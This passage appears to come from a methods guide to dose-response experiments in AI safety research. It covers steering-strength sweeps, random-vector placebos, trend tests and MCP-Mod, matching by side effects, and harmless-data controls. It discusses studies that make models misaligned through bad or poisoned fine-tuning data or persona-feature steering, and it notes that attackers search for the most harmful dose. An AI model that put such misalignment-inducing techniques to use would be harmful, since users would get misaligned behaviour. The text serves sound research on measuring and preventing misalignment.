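The negative results are much weaker evidence, because a feature that failed at a steering strength of 0.4 might work at 0.8, or it might work at 0.1 and break the model at 0.4. The same caution applies to the reversed test, in which OpenAI steered the original model away from the features and found that many of the best realigning features had little power to misalign it. OpenAI suggests that these features protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona features cause it.

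A difference in starting points could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose steering changes the log-odds of misalignment by 5 in either direction. It would cut the rate in a misaligned model from 50% to 0.7%, but raise the rate in an aligned model only from 0.001% to 0.15%, an increase that a normal test would miss. The misaligned persona features did misalign the original model, so they must have had a larger effect, but that could be a difference of degree. Steering in both directions at several strengths would help separate the two explanations.

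Screening at one strength is still reasonable because it reduces the number of conditions. Testing 1,000 features at eight strengths would take 8,000 conditions, while testing them all at one strength and then sweeping the best 20 at eight takes 1,160.

### Planning a sweep

A sweep should begin with a small pilot, because a range that suits one model can be useless for another. Suppose an experimenter measures dose as a share of the typical activation length and tries 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64 on 20 prompts each. If 0.01 has no effect and 0.64 produces gibberish, the main sweep should cover the doses between them.

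*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* fits a curve only if it has at least five doses, over at least a fourfold range that contains the half-maximal dose. Only one of 25 pairs of sweeps in the earlier study's data met this standard. That study had found no usable estimate for three model families, but the newer paper calculated the ratio in every case by using better-chosen doses. The missing estimates therefore came from the choice of doses, not the models.

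The main sweep should space its doses by a constant factor. For example, seven doses from 1 to 64 could double each time (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) or increase in equal steps of 10.5. If the half-maximal dose is 4, the equal steps put only one dose below it and miss most of the rise in response. In the example from the pilot, doubling gives 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32.

The experimenter should also record the dose that the software actually added. *Genesis Steering* (2026) labels its doses on a scale anchored to one layer but steers at another. The dose added was 1.36 times the labeled dose in one model and 1.14 times in the other.

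A sweep can also include zero and reversed doses. When some weak steering produced small gains in general knowledge, Yang and colleagues tried steering the other way. This removed the gains or turned them into losses, so they are hard to explain as a general benefit of slight disturbance.

A reversed dose is harder to interpret during training, because the model can adapt to it. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. They used only one random seed per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

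A sweep should include the random-vector placebo at every dose, because the damage from a random vector also depends on its size. Nadaf ran a random control at the same strengths as the persona subspace and found no misalignment at any of them, but used only one random draw. Ten random vectors at five doses require 50 conditions, while the real vector needs only 11 (five positive doses, five negative doses and zero). Using fewer prompts for each random vector reduces the compute needed.

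A sweep should report at least one measure of side effects beside the main result. *Genesis Steering* gives the rate of the target behaviour at each dose, its standard error, and the shares of degenerate and off-topic answers, so readers can see whether a high rate comes from a model that still works. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the researchers rejected some of the best-scoring coefficients because they did worse on side-effect checks.

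One side-effect measure may not represent the others. When Yang and colleagues ranked methods by the damage each did, the order depended on the measure. Needless refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other kinds of damage, so a method that scored well on fluency or mathematics could still make the model refuse too much.

The experimenter should choose a setting on one set of prompts and measure its performance on another. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) selects a strength on separate calibration data and keeps it fixed during testing. When neighbouring strengths score about equally well, it chooses one in a stable region of the curve over an isolated peak. The score there is less likely to be due to chance, and a small change in the delivered dose will hurt performance less.

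### How to spend 24 fine-tuning runs

Testing another steering strength only requires generating more answers, but testing another mixing fraction requires fine-tuning another model. A researcher with enough compute for 24 fine-tuning runs could train 12 seeds at each of two fractions or three seeds at each of eight.

Suppose the misalignment rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the levels are evenly spaced. The table gives the smallest true effect that each design would detect 80% of the time, using an ordinary test at the 5% level:

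| Design | Difference between two chosen levels | Straight-line rise over the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels, 12 seeds each | 12 points | 12 points |
| 4 levels, 6 seeds each | 17 points | 16 points |
| 8 levels, 3 seeds each | 24 points | 18 points |

A two-level design is best for showing that misalignment rises from one level to the other. The eight-level design would need about 56 runs to estimate a straight-line rise as precisely. But two levels can't show what happens in between. If misalignment peaks in the middle and returns to its starting value, the two-level design will find no effect however many seeds it uses. Eight levels would show the peak if it were large enough, and could show which two neighbouring levels a 40-point jump falls between.

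Every dose is compared with zero, so extra runs at zero are often worth having. Six seeds at zero and three at each of six other levels also make 24 runs. The smallest difference this design can detect between any one level and zero is 21 points, instead of 24 points.

If little is known about the curve, a two-stage sweep is better than a single-stage one. The researcher could train one model at each of eight levels, then use the other 16 runs to train four new seeds at each of the four most informative levels. The final test should use only the new seeds, because chance variation in the first eight runs affected which levels were chosen.

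### Trend tests and MCP-Mod

With only a few seeds per level, comparing levels in pairs wastes information, so a trend test combines all the levels. The analyst multiplies each level's average by a weight, adds the results, and checks whether the sum is larger than chance would produce. For five evenly spaced levels, the weights for testing a straight-line trend are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

These weights work well if the response rises steadily, but they can miss a peak completely. Responses of 10%, 19%, 22%, 19% and 10% give a weighted sum of zero.

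Drug researchers use a method called MCP-Mod, short for "multiple comparison procedure and modelling", for this problem. Frank Bretz, José Pinheiro and Michael Branson introduced it in 2005, and the European Medicines Agency endorsed it in 2014 for choosing doses in mid-stage trials. The analyst lists several plausible curve shapes before seeing the data, then tests for each shape using the weights best suited to detecting it. The analyst fits a curve and estimates a dose only if at least one shape passes its test.

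Suppose a fine-tuning experiment gives misalignment rates of 4%, 15%, 19%, 17% and 8% when bad examples make up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, with a standard error of 4 points at each level. Three candidate shapes give these results:

| Shape | Weights | Weighted sum | Sum divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Early plateau | −3, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 32 | 2.31 |
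| Peak in the middle | −2, 1, 2, 1, −2 | 46 | 3.07 |

Testing three shapes gives three chances of a false positive, so the threshold has to be higher than for one. A simple correction puts it at about 2.1. The straight line falls below that, and the other two shapes exceed it, with the peak scoring well above the other. This is good evidence that the share of bad data affects misalignment, even though a straight-line test alone would not have detected the effect.

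In the second stage, the analyst fits the shape that did best, or averages over the shapes that passed. The fitted curve in this example peaks at 5 points above its starting value, when about 11% of the data is bad. A full analysis would also give an interval around that estimate.

Listing several shapes in advance guards against choosing a curve because it gives an attractive answer. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* specified one formula in advance, but it fit best in only one of five cases. The estimated shift between chat and agent varied by up to a factor of three between formulas, although its direction was much more stable. MCP-Mod can still fail if none of the listed shapes resembles the true one. For steering, the list should include a shape with a peak, since strong doses often break the model.

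### Comparing methods at equal side effects

Two steering directions with the same coefficient can disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at an equal side effect in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026). They asked whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations also steers best, and tested a series of directions between a good detector, or probe, and the difference of means.

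They measured the side effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They set the budget to the divergence produced by modest steering along the difference of means. They then tested each direction at six strengths and estimated its effect at exactly that budget.

Because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push's strength when the push is small, they interpolated the effect linearly against the square root of the divergence. Suppose one strength gives a divergence of 0.0004 and an effect of 0.20, and the next gives 0.0036 and 0.50. The square roots of the divergences are 0.02 and 0.06. A divergence budget of 0.0016 has a square root of 0.04, halfway between them, so the estimated effect is 0.35.

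The best probes were poor at steering towards truthfulness. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, steering along a good probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. The probe direction disturbed neutral text less, so the push could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the same disturbance budget, but most of it was in directions other than the difference of means. A push 1.5 times as strong along a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the difference of means moves the activations only 0.375 times as far along the difference of means.

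A fixed budget is a single setting, so the ranking could depend on it. Sadeghi and Becker checked budgets from one quarter of the original to four times the original. The best steering direction stayed on the side nearer the difference of means for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. The check used saved averages and had no confidence intervals.

They also chose the best direction on one set of test items and confirmed it on another. On the new items, the chosen direction for sentiment had 27% to 56% more effect than the difference of means. But when they used the same texts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Testing on new items had guarded against a chance result, but not against one caused by a peculiarity of the experimental setup.

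A placebo can be matched to the real intervention by the size of its side effects. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards admitting that they did not know an answer, abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models' wrong answers had been inconsistent. Random directions that disturbed Wikipedia text equally raised it by only 1 to 9 points. Matching the disturbance on Wikipedia text does not guarantee that question answering is disturbed equally, but it makes for a much fairer comparison than matching coefficients.

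The right quantity to match when comparing methods depends on the outcome being studied. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information without losing the rest. It varies the strength of each method and compares only versions that perform equally well on the information they should keep. Matching the share of parameters deleted would not have been enough for a fair comparison, because when two of the methods deleted the same share, one made the model forget more of the targeted information but also lose more useful knowledge.

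Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by plotting the target effect against the average of 11 side effects at every strength. No steering method achieved a larger effect than prompting without causing more side effects. They then randomly reweighted the 11 measures a million times. In the smaller model, this result held in 99.8% of cases when all weightings were equally likely, but in 88.6% when a few measures dominated. Steering could still produce larger effects, so someone willing to accept more side effects might reasonably prefer it.

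### A control with harmless data

Fine-tuning experiments need a placebo too, and the best one is usually harmless data that matches the bad data in amount and variety. Nadaf trained a model on about 230,000 tokens of bad data from four domains and measured the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers. The bad data raised it by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm), and a matched mixture of harmless data raised it by 115.2 nats, or 90% as much.

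Only 13.0 nats of the 128.2-nat rise were specific to bad data (confidence interval 8.5 to 17.5), but without the harmless mixture, the whole rise would have looked like the effect of bad data. Fine-tuning also made a matching set of aligned answers more likely, so much of the rise may reflect a general change in how the model responds, though Nadaf did not identify the cause.

When the models wrote answers freely, 26.9% of the answers were misaligned after training on the bad mixture, compared with 1.0% after training on the harmless one. The harmless control therefore reproduced most of the effect on log-probability but almost none of the effect on freely written answers, so the large rise in log-probability was mostly not a rise in misalignment.

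Nadaf also concludes that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains makes a model more misaligned. The harmless mixture is weaker evidence for that claim. The gap of 13.0 nats between bad and harmless data shows that bad content matters when the data covers four domains. Showing that the spread matters would also require a smaller gap with one domain. The rate of misaligned answers does not establish this either, because it was not reliably higher with four domains than with one.

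### Where pharmacology is a poor guide

An experimenter can test every steering strength on identical copies of a model with the same prompts, whereas drug trials have to give different doses to different patients or wait for one dose to wear off before giving the next. If the scores at two strengths have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt needs only a fifth as many prompts at each strength as using different prompts for each. Independent models, seeds or vectors are usually scarcer than prompts, and adding prompts cannot make up for having too few of them.

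A sweep on a model can cover more of the dose-response curve than a drug trial can. Experimenters can raise the dose until the model produces nonsense and then reset it, whereas an ethical trial would avoid such an overdose. They can also apply a negative dose, which is impossible with a drug.

Results also transfer less easily between models than between patients. Pharmacologists can often adjust a dose for body weight or kidney function, and patients in a trial usually resemble those who will take the drug later. Jeong found that dividing by activation length is not enough of an adjustment for models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the half-maximal dose was 38% lower in the agent than in chat for a Gemma model, but 21% higher for a Llama model. The few models tested are also not a random sample of the models that developers will build next.

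Safety researchers may also need to find the most harmful dose, whereas a drug company looks for one that helps most patients and can recommend it on the label. An attacker can search for the prompt, or the amount of poisoned data, that does the most harm to a model's behavior, so a low average over the tested doses offers little protection if one of them is dangerous.
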